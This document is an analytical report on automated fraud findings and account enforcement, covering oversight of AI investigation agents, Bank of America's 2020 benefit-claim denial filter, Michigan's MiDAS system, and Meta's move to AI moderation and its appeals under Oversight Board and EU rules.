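A working link doesn't prove that the evidence influenced the recommendation. Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of cited evidence and reran the case to see whether the model stopped citing it and changed its reasoning or decision as expected. It did so 57 percent of the time with retrieval alone and 76 percent with the full system. In the rest, the citation may have been what they call decorative. An investigator who refuted the evidence cited in this way might wrongly conclude that the case against the customer no longer held, or that it had ever depended on that evidence.

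Links also don't help with the cycling race, because the narrative has no sentence about it to link. Torres and colleagues partly address such omissions by making the model list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. A model that treats the race as irrelevant may leave it off that list too, so the log is a better safeguard. It includes every record the agent opened, so the software can show the investigator the ones that the narrative doesn't use. In a large case there would be many unused records, but the agent could give a reason for each group of exclusions, such as "zero-value transfers". Fu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of deliberate exclusions for much the same purpose.

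The log and the links don't show evidence that the agent never looked for. Co-Investigator AI has the same limit. Its checking agent compares the draft with what the other agents found, so it can't identify searches they should have made but didn't.

### Blind reviews and planted cases

A blind second review can catch that kind of omission. The second investigator gets the alert and access to the bank's records, but not the agent's narrative or the first investigator's conclusion. In the invented queue, repeating one in ten of the 1,400 reviews this way would cost $2,800 at $20 each. It would probably cost more in practice, since the second investigator works without the agent's narrative. The bank would learn how often investigators reach a different answer when the agent hasn't suggested one.

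A less demanding version asks the investigator to write down a provisional view of the raw alert before reading the narrative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, and found that these reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a bank that surveyed its staff might well remove the feature that was helping.

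Planted cases measure vigilance more directly. The bank adds a few cases whose answers it already knows, such as an innocent customer with a damning narrative, or a real fraud with the decisive payment deleted. If an investigator catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the investigator's true catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 percent. That range is wide but enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who accepts almost everything. The bank has to keep planted cases separate from live ones so that nobody freezes a real account or reports an invented crime to the authorities.

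Planting errors may also help reviewers stay alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Reviewers face the same difficulty as an agent improves, because they will go for days without seeing a mistake and may then overlook an important one. None of the research described here tests whether planted errors would counteract this in fraud work.

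### Overrides and caseloads

Banks can easily track how often investigators override the agent, and Gabani includes override analysis in the monitoring that such systems need. This rate is hard to interpret by itself. At OCBC, analysts rejected 11 percent of the alerts, which is consistent with either a good classifier or a mediocre one combined with persuasive narratives.

The override rate becomes informative once the bank has an independent estimate of the agent's errors. In the invented queue, 68 percent of flags are wrong. The good reviewers override 56 percent of all flags, and the weak ones override 14 percent. The bank knows from blind reviews that most flags are wrong, so it can tell that 14 percent is far too low. If only 5 percent of the agent's flags were wrong, the same 14 percent would suggest that reviewers were releasing fraudsters.

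A target for overrides would spoil the measure. Investigators who had to reject one case in ten would find one to reject.

None of these checks will work if investigators lack the time to use them. Suppose an investigator used to spend two hours on a case and closed four a day. If the agent cuts the work to twelve minutes and the bank raises the quota to forty, the investigator has no time left to open the records or ask what is missing. With a quota of sixteen, the investigator would still close four times as many cases as before and have half an hour for each. FIS promises to turn hours into minutes, but that doesn't settle how much of the saved time the bank will use for checking.

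A bank that limits caseloads has to leave some cases unread or hire more people. OCBC set its threshold partly to fit what its analysts could handle, and in tests on past cases about one mule in five scored too low to raise an alert. Zhang and colleagues accepted those misses, reasoning that a lower threshold would have given the analysts more alerts than they could review properly.

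## Automated fraud findings without investigation: Bank of America and Michigan

OCBC limited its alerts to the number its analysts could review properly. In 2020, Bank of America received a surge of fraud claims and used software to reject many of them without an investigation. A few years earlier, Michigan's unemployment agency had used software to determine that people had committed fraud. Both systems applied simple rules to records and did not look into cases as an investigator would, and neither was an AI agent. Regulators, courts and auditors have documented the results.

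### The Bank of America filter

Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. Cardholders could report stolen money and ask for it back. Until late September 2020, staff investigated these claims individually. They could compare the place of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home and habits, check footage from the bank's own cash machines, and contact the cardholder, according to the *Consent Order* (2022), the bank's settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

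Claims surged during the pandemic, and the bank had good reason to distrust some of them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) describes warnings from law enforcement about people who obtained benefits they weren't entitled to or falsely claimed theft. California's auditor put fraudulent benefit claims in the state at nearly $10.4 billion. But many people who reported a theft were telling the truth, since thieves were also stealing tens of millions of dollars from cardholders' accounts.

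From 28 September 2020, the bank ran every claim through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank decided that no theft had occurred, denied the claim and froze the account. It took none of the investigative steps it had used before.

The first indicator covered withdrawals made with a PIN that the cardholder said somebody else had obtained. In practice, it flagged every disputed cash-machine withdrawal. It therefore could not separate honest claims from dishonest ones, and the share of its flags that were correct was the base rate of fraud among those claims. The filter wrongly flagged 100 percent of honest people who reported a cash-machine theft, compared with the 10 percent of legitimate customers wrongly flagged by the agent in the invented payment queue.

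A correct PIN is some evidence that the cardholder made the withdrawal, but these cards had only a magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy than a chip. The bank had been putting chips in its other debit cards since 2014. It says its contract with California did not provide for chips and that it needed the state's permission.

Lindsay McClure, one of the cardholders who sued, reported a $1,003 withdrawal in Los Angeles. She says she was 127 miles away at the time and told the bank so. A representative told her that a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days, but the bank's denial letter was dated the next day. Comparing the two locations was one of the checks the bank had just dropped.

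The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 California claims that it had already investigated and paid. Kuang Ting Chong reported a $1,000 theft in July 2020, and in early September the bank told him his refund was permanent. A month later it took the money back, which left his account below zero. His next benefit payments went towards the debt. The bank refunded him again in December, after he sued.

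People with frozen accounts went weeks or months without their benefits. The CFPB found that some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's benefits agency, which resolved only 1 percent of its incoming calls in August 2020. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. It made an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

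In March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could then verify their identity with the bank itself. It kept using the filter to deny claims until a court order stopped it on 8 June.

### The duty to investigate

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rules that put it into effect, govern what a US bank must do when a customer reports an unauthorised electronic transfer:

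1. The bank must investigate, decide whether there was an error, and report the result within 10 business days.
2. It may take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those first 10 business days. Some disputes allow 90 days, including those over card purchases in shops, but cash-machine withdrawals do not.
3. If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must explain its findings within three.

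The bank also has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer. This makes practical sense because the bank holds the transaction records and may hold the camera footage, while the customer can usually only deny making the transfer.

An investigation must be reasonable, and the bank must at least review its own records on the alleged error. The CFPB found that Bank of America did not meet this standard because it denied about 188,000 claims based only on the filter's result. The order defines these claimants as people the bank wrongly denied, though the bank did not have to compensate anyone whom a state later found ineligible for benefits. The filter identified the type of claim a cardholder had made, but nobody examined whether the cardholder had made the withdrawal.

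According to ABC7 News, the bank argued in its defence that honest cardholders could reopen a claim just by asking, and that criminals could withdraw a provisional credit before the bank had time to refute their claim. The second argument has some force, because the law can require a bank to pay before it knows whether a claim is valid.

Even so, the costs do not favour automatic denial. Suppose a claim is for $1,000. Paying a dishonest claimant costs the bank $1,000. Denying an honest one costs the cardholder $1,000 plus, say, $500 in further losses from having no money. Under the threshold rule for freezing accounts, the bank should deny an unexamined claim only if the chance that it is dishonest exceeds $1,500 / ($1,500 + $1,000), or 60 percent. The first indicator would have been justified only if more than 60 percent of all cash-machine claims were dishonest and the bank could not investigate.

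No reliable figure for that share is public. In California, the bank rejected about 150,000 of roughly 250,000 claims, according to ABC7 News. About 27,000 cardholders appealed, and the bank refunded about 15,000 of them. More than half of the appeals succeeded, but honest people may have been more likely to appeal. If the bank had counted only successful appeals as errors, its error rate would have been about 10 percent, because it would have treated the about 123,000 denials that were not appealed as correct.

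In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that determining fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". At one hour per claim, about 130 full-time investigators could have handled 188,000 claims in the 36 weeks that the filter ran. The hour is a guess, and the bank would have needed to investigate the dishonest claims too. But a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets could easily have afforded even several hundred extra staff, though it might not have been able to train them fast enough.

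The CFPB's order bars the bank from denying these cardholders' claims or freezing their accounts solely on a fraud filter's result, and requires it to consider all relevant information. The bank can still use a filter to raise alerts. The order does not require a person to investigate, so it allows an AI agent to do so. An earlier injunction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021), was stricter. It barred the bank from considering the filter's result at all when investigating claims from the Californians it covered.

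### Penalties, redress and a pending trial

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and OCC (2022) announced a separate fine of $125 million for unfair practices and weak risk management. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings. The two fines total about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, eight times the assumed $150 cost of a wrongful freeze in the invented queue. The fines also cover other failings, such as hours-long phone waits, so the filter accounts for only part of the total.

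In addition to the fines, the bank had to pay affected cardholders the stolen amount and a lump sum for the time they had spent without access to their money. Anyone who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022) puts the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The OCC ended its order in June 2026, as Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. The CFPB's order is due to run until at least July 2027, and the bureau's case page listed no early termination as of June 2026.

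Cardholders are still suing Bank of America. In June 2025, a federal court in San Diego allowed more than 100,000 Californians to sue as a group. The bank argued that it had already compensated them all in full, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. It later asked the court to break up the group, citing new evidence of benefits fraud, as Perera (2026) reports in *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*.

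On 18 August 2026, the court sent the main claims to trial. The cardholders can seek triple damages under the Act as well as punitive damages. In *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), Altshuler Berzon, one of the cardholders' law firms, quotes the judge as finding a genuine dispute over whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression", and a jury could still find that it did not.

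### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud among people who had claimed benefits. Until August 2015, the system could make fraud findings and set penalties without human involvement. It also checked claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. The state official who later led the clean-up told the Associated Press (2017) that Michigan's financial penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country.

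One source of error was averaging quarterly wages across weeks. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $6,000. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $460 a week, so she seems to have worked throughout and hidden her wages while claiming, even though she and her employer both reported accurately. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

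Many people did not know that they had to defend themselves. Some notices went to online accounts that their owners never saw, according to Associated Press (2017). In April 2016, the state auditor found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). People also missed the deadline to appeal because of poor notice.

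Only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to auditor's figures in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The article calls this a 92 percent error rate, but the figure covers only appealed cases.

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from the first batch of the agency's own review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 findings and reversed 20,965. By August 2017, the agency had reviewed all the unappealed findings, and the reversal rate for those made by computer alone had fallen to 85 percent.

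| How the agency made the finding | Stage of the review | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | First batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Complete, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff | Partial, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then staff | Complete, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete figures, which imply that about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70 percent, were reversed. The fraud cases from this period involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case or had committed fraud. The often-quoted figure of 20,000 falsely accused people is the number the agency had acknowledged by early 2017, before it finished the review.

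In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so they could still owe money after the reversal. MiDAS could correctly identify an overpayment but wrongly label it fraud, much as the agent at Meta often had its facts right but misjudged them. The mistake was serious because the fraud finding brought the penalty.

### What staff involvement changed

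The agency reversed 85 percent of the findings made by computer alone and 44 percent of those that staff had also handled. This comparison cannot establish that human review halves the error rate.

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so those that went to an investigator may have been stronger from the start, or different in other ways. Staff handling also coincided with contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). An investigator who had heard the claimant's explanation had evidence that the computer lacked, so the figures cannot separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of contacting the claimant. The two may call for different remedies, because software can also ask claimants for an explanation.

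The comparison does show that a person's involvement was not enough. More than four in ten of the findings that staff had handled failed when the agency looked again. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the 6,872 reversals it had made in this group by May 2017:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
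|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaged wages alone led to reversals in 34 percent of the 14,454 cases reviewed by then. If those findings had all been sound, the reversal rate would have been about 13 percent. Most of these errors therefore probably came from the agency's bad rule rather than from tired or careless investigators, and the findings went through even with a person involved. Automation bias may have contributed, but even an alert investigator would have approved the findings if the agency's policy treated averaged wages as proof.

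Once the federal government had disallowed averaging, the agency could uphold a finding only if the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Employers often did not, and the agency then reversed the finding. Some of the people it cleared this way may have worked while claiming benefits. The rates of 85 and 44 percent therefore measure how often the agency could not support its accusation, which is somewhat different from how often the accused were innocent.

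### The lawsuits in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal suit over MiDAS in early 2017. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement as making binding the changes the agency had made since it stopped automatic findings. By then, Michigan had also passed a law against fraud findings without human involvement, according to the Associated Press. In August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed.

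Refunds returned money that the state should not have taken, but they did not compensate anyone for the harm done in the meantime. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that a separate class action in state court sought damages for that harm. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million that autumn, seven years after the automatic findings ended.

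The state also decided to replace MiDAS, which had cost $47 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte for a $78 million contract, and that the designers of MiDAS had intended it to run without human oversight.

### From signal to finding

A disputed withdrawal made with the right PIN deserves a closer look, and so do wages reported for a quarter in which somebody claimed benefits. Both organisations could reasonably have raised an alert in these cases, but they were wrong to treat the alert as the final decision.

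That shortcut moved the burden of proof onto the accused cardholders. The law required Bank of America to show that a cardholder had authorised a withdrawal, but cardholders had to ask for reconsideration and send whatever evidence they could find. The denial letter told everyone whose cash-machine claim the filter had rejected that the bank suspected fraud or suspicious activity, but it gave no facts that they could dispute. Azuri Moon, another of the cardholders who sued, faxed the bank a police report and was told a month later that it had not arrived.

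While Michigan's agency averaged wages, it counted the lack of a weekly breakdown against the claimant. In the later review, the missing breakdown counted in the claimant's favour. As a result, thousands of findings were overturned, though the evidence in those cases had hardly changed.

Freezing money makes this worse because it makes it harder for the cardholder to respond. Someone who cannot pay a phone bill will struggle to spend hours on hold. Candace Koole reported the theft of $8,760 and received a denial dated one day later. The bank then blocked her access to her benefits for more than three months and refunded her only after she joined a lawsuit.

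### Would an agent that investigates avoid this?

An investigating agent would probably have helped more at Bank of America than in Michigan. The bank justified its filter mainly by the volume of claims, and it is easy to run more copies of an agent. Meta's agent took just under three minutes per review. At that speed, two copies running around the clock could have examined all 188,000 claims in the time the filter was in use. Bank claims may take longer to review, but even if each took ten times as long, about 16 copies would have been enough.

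An agent with access to the bank's records could have compared a withdrawal's location and amount with the cardholder's habits. Chong had told the bank that the withdrawal was in a different city from his usual withdrawals and about double his typical amount. The agent could also have seen that the bank had already investigated his claim and paid it. A denial letter based on such checks could have included the facts behind the decision, so that a cardholder could point out a mistake.

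In Michigan, an agent could have dealt with some of the errors that staff missed by writing to claimants, reopening a case when a late document came in, and confirming that there was an overpayment before alleging fraud. Errors of these three kinds account for 27.5 percent of the staff-assisted reversals in the May 2017 count.

But wage averaging accounts for 72 percent, and an agent that followed the agency's procedure would have averaged wages too. A strong model might notice that a quarterly total doesn't show which weeks someone worked, but that would help only if the agency let it depart from the procedure or at least read its objections. If it asked the employer for weekly figures and got no reply, the field would stay blank and the agency's default would decide the case.

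Wage records also seldom show intent, since a claimant who misread a form can leave the same record as one who lied on it. Most of the people cleared in the full review had been overpaid without meaning to cheat. An agent could ask for an explanation, but it would then have to judge whether to believe the answer, and the tests of agents facing dishonest callers give little reason to trust its judgment.

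Cheaper investigations could also lead to more accusations. If an agent cut the share of wrong findings from 85 to 10 percent, but the agency then made eight and a half times as many findings, it would wrongly accuse as many people as before. MiDAS had already reviewed claims going back six years, and an agency with an agent that could work continuously would have even less reason to limit its review to that period.

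The most serious objection is that the operator may not let the agent investigate properly. Bank of America already had a process for investigating claims, but switched it off for those its filter caught. The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would get some cases wrong. A bank under the same pressure could limit its agent to two lookups per claim, or tell it to deny whenever it was unsure. The result could resemble the filter, except that each denial would come with a file that looked like an investigation. Regulators could see that the bank had relied on the filter alone. It would be harder for them to see that none of an agent's dozen lookups could have changed the answer.

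An operator or a regulator can test whether an agent's lookups affect its decisions by giving it pairs of invented claims that differ in one important fact. In one claim, the disputed withdrawal is at the cardholder's usual cash machine, and in the other it is 127 miles away while the cardholder's phone and other purchases are at home. If the agent denies both claims in every such pair, its lookups don't affect the outcome and it is working as another filter.

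## Account bans and AI enforcement at Meta

Someone who loses a Facebook or Instagram account mostly has to rely on Meta's appeal process, whereas Bank of America's cardholders could sue under a law that required the bank to investigate. Meta is now moving much of its rule enforcement from human reviewers to AI systems. In 2025 and 2026, many people who believed the company had banned them by mistake could not get a person there to look at their case.

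### From contractors to AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the companies that had supplied reviewers. The AI systems are meant for repetitive reviews of graphic material and for areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Meta intends to deploy each system only after it consistently outperforms the current method.

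Meta says people will keep "a key role" in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. This is weaker than a promise that a person will read every appeal. It also allows software to impose the initial ban, which is the highest of the four levels of delegation.

According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that language models had already taken over half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The headline of Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) overstates this, because the target concerns review tasks rather than staff. The Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta denies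 that cost is the main reason.

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have published a figure showing whether it is on course. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that under a broader plan to replace staff, Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60 percent, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had achieved less than it hoped. That plan covered the company's workforce in general, so its failure doesn't mean that the change in content review has slowed.

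### What the accuracy figures leave open

Meta's announcement included results from early tests:

| Problem | Result reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| Scammers after login details | 5,000 attempts a day found that no review team had caught |
| Fake celebrity accounts | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations caught, with the rate of mistakes down by more than 60% |
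| Scam ads and other serious violations | 7% fewer views |

These are the company's own figures. The announcement does not give the number of cases tested or define what counts as a mistake, and none of the results concerns wrongly banned accounts.

Meta has also said that its language models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Both figures could be true even if the models wrongly punish more people than human reviewers do. Suppose 3,100 posts break the rules. Human reviewers catch 2,300 of them, miss 800 and remove 200 harmless posts, which makes 1,000 errors. The AI system catches 2,530, misses 570 and removes 300 harmless posts, which makes 870 errors. The AI system has made 13 percent fewer errors and caught 10 percent more violations, but it has also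 removed 50 percent more harmless posts. Meta may well have reduced both kinds of error, but these two figures aren't enough to establish that.

The tests may also be out of date. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but the Financial Times reported that Meta had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It is unclear which model produced the published results, and switching models can change which cases a system gets wrong. One insider told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. Meta rejects the criticism.

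According to heise, Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If a reviewer wrongly rejected an appeal, the models may have learned to repeat the mistake. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to train and test its models on, while scammers adapt to the models.

### Why a platform would want this

There are good reasons to use AI here even if it saves no money. Some reviewers spend all day looking at graphic content that nobody should have to see for a living. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, list sparing reviewers this material as a possible benefit (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also hope for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations.

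Language coverage is another reason to use AI for enforcement. Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta says the new ones work in the languages of 98 percent of people online. A scam in a language that few reviewers read might otherwise go unreviewed for a long time.

AI can also detect combinations of events that reviewers miss. Meta describes a case in which someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password, and then edited the profile. A person looking at each event separately would see nothing wrong, but the system identified a takeover. Acting within seconds can prevent most of the harm from a hijacked account or a live scam.

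Consistency is a more mixed benefit. Two tired reviewers may unfairly treat the same post differently. A single model is less likely to, but if it misreads a local joke, it will probably misread it everywhere. Aswad and colleagues warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

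### What banned users were told

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts her case from reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. Meta's only explanation for the Facebook ban was that the account "doesn't follow our rules". She appealed, and within minutes Meta told her that the case was closed and she could not appeal again. AI chatbots answered her questions but could not solve the problem, and she never reached a person. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta pointed to a support blog post that included news of its AI assistant.

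The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met the terms for submission in a case on account bans it decided in June 2026. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost an account or thought the reason was wrong, according to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta rejected some users' appeals within moments. Others had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, and still got no useful help. Some opened a new account to subscribe, and Meta banned that one too, because banned users may not open new accounts.

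Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation, the worst of the accusations, although they had never posted anything related to it. In July 2025, BBC News reported on three people whom Instagram had banned for the same reason. They had already tried the ordinary appeal, but Meta restored their accounts after the BBC asked about them. Bank of America had made a similar exception for complaints that reached its executives.

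Meta can ban an account over a single post containing child exploitation, and few people would want it to wait for a second post. But under this rule, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose someone posts 500 innocent pictures a year, and software wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million as child exploitation. That person would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing their account each year. On a service with a billion such users, that would mean about 500,000 false accusations a year.

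In a public comment to the Oversight Board, one commenter from Thailand described how losing a personal account can also mean losing business pages and advertising accounts. Other users were banned after a stranger broke into their accounts and used them. Meta's hijacked-account queue is supposed to prevent that error.

### What is known about the cause

Meta is known to have banned people by mistake, because it has restored some of their accounts. It is much harder to show that a language model made any particular mistake, because Meta has used older kinds of automatic detection for years and a banned user cannot see which system flagged the account or whether a person agreed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, may be right to blame AI moderation for mistaken deletions, and also reports that the only way to appeal is often through more AI.

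The dates also don't show whether language models were involved in the bans that the BBC reported. Those bans came well before the March 2026 announcement, but language models may already have been reviewing many cases when those users lost their accounts. Summaries of the Financial Times report disagree about when the models took over the first half of review requests. The Decoder puts it in 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, puts it in 2026.

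A rejection within minutes suggests that nobody read the appeal, though a hurried reviewer could also close a case that quickly. 凤凰网科技 reports that human reviewers usually handle appeals, which seems to conflict with the many accounts of instant refusal. Both could be true if people review most appeals but not those in some serious categories, or if reviewers spend only seconds on each, but only Meta has the records needed to check.

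In June 2025, Meta admitted that a technical error had led it to suspend some Facebook groups wrongly. The commenter from Thailand mentions a group of bird photographers and thinks the AI misclassified the feathers in their photos as something obscene. That explanation is a guess, though a natural one for somebody who has been given no reason.

### The Oversight Board's decision

In June 2026, in its first decision on a permanent ban, the Board agreed with Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, which the Board read as credible threats to shoot her. Three other posts, including one with a sexual slur against the same journalist, also broke Meta's rules.

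Meta's internal experts decided to ban the account, so the case was not a test of AI enforcement. The journalist had complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed the slur but did not act on the threats. It banned the account only after her second. The Oversight Board was seriously concerned that the threats had stayed up for so long and that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse. The journalist was reporting a violation of Meta's rules, while the people the BBC wrote about were accused of one, but all of them needed a way around the normal process. Her case is also a fair argument for faster automatic review.

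The Board was most critical of the rules themselves. Meta can permanently ban an account for one sufficiently serious violation or for accumulated strikes. Strikes expire after a year, and an account loses more features as they add up. Meta's explanations of these two routes are scattered over several pages and contradict each other. On one page, five strikes may lead to a 30-day restriction on creating content, while on another the same penalty comes only after ten.

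Meta has almost no penalties between a warning and a ban on Instagram. It does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Its main intermediate penalty is to stop an account from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. The banned account had received such restrictions ten times, with no visible effect on its behaviour. The Board would prefer a penalty that temporarily stops people from posting. In uncertain cases, a mistaken penalty of this kind would also do less harm than a mistaken permanent ban, because it could be reversed.

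The decision sets out principles for Meta and other platforms, four of which bear directly on automated enforcement:

- When a platform imposes a penalty, it should promptly tell the user which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal. People who have lost their accounts should still be able to see this.
- A platform should publish the number of strikes that leads to each penalty, including a permanent ban, and list the violations that lead to a ban at once.
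- It should tell users what part automation played in reviewing them and in imposing the penalty.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and platforms should give priority to human review in "edge cases".

The Board argues that an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. An appeal could avoid this by considering a new statement from the user or using a different reviewer. Ault's appeal closed within minutes and may have done neither.

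Prioritizing edge cases for human review falls well short of giving everyone a human reviewer, partly for a practical reason: scammers can appeal too, with almost no effort. If 100,000 people a day appealed against a ban and each appeal took ten minutes, Meta would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. A company of its size could afford that, but scammers could easily double the number of appeals. If human review is reserved for edge cases, software will probably choose them, and a model that wrongly labels a family photograph as abuse with high confidence will not flag it as an edge case. I think a permanent ban for a single violation should get human review on appeal however confident the software is, because one error does the most harm in those cases.

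Meta does not have to adopt any of this. It must answer the Board's formal recommendations within 60 days, but the Board treated this case as a pilot and issued none. *Metas oversight board says account bans lack due process transparency* (2026) quotes Meta welcoming the decision and pointing out that the Board had upheld the ban. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* found it unclear whether Meta planned any substantive changes.

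The Oversight Board also cannot help most banned users, because it has no mandate yet to accept cases on accounts, as Board member McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. He credits Meta for its AI support assistant, which is meant to show users why Meta removed their content and how to appeal. By then, attackers had used Meta's AI support to take over accounts. On 2 December 2026, the Board announced another case on a disabled account, which had Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, so this case may produce the first such recommendations that Meta has to answer.

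### Appeals under EU law

In the European Union, much of what the Board asks for is already a legal duty. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives a banned user three things:

1. A statement of reasons. The platform must set out the facts behind its decision, the rule or law it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can object.
2. A free complaint to the platform, which the user can make for at least six months after the decision. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.
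3. An outside dispute body, certified by a national regulator. It normally decides within 90 days and charges the user little or nothing. The platform has to engage with it in good faith but does not have to obey its decision.

If Ault had lived in Berlin, a notice that her account "doesn't follow our rules" would not have been enough, because it names no rule and no facts. She would also have had six months to complain. The software could still have banned her without human involvement, since the Act requires staff only at the complaint stage. The Act does not define how much staff must do at that stage, and EU data-protection law raises the same question about automated decisions. An employee who approves hundreds of the software's answers to complaints an hour might satisfy the Act's wording without protecting users.

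Under the Act, a platform owes no statement of reasons when it removes deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, because explaining each decision would mainly help spammers. If software mistakes an honest seller for a spammer, the seller could therefore receive no explanation of the decision they need to challenge. The Act covers online platforms, including marketplaces, but not a bank's decision to freeze an account.

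The law has not been enough to make these rights work. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Act, partly because their appeal process did not appear to let users explain themselves or send evidence. Meta disagreed. The Oversight Board's call for written reasons eight months later concerned the same gap between law and practice.

### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

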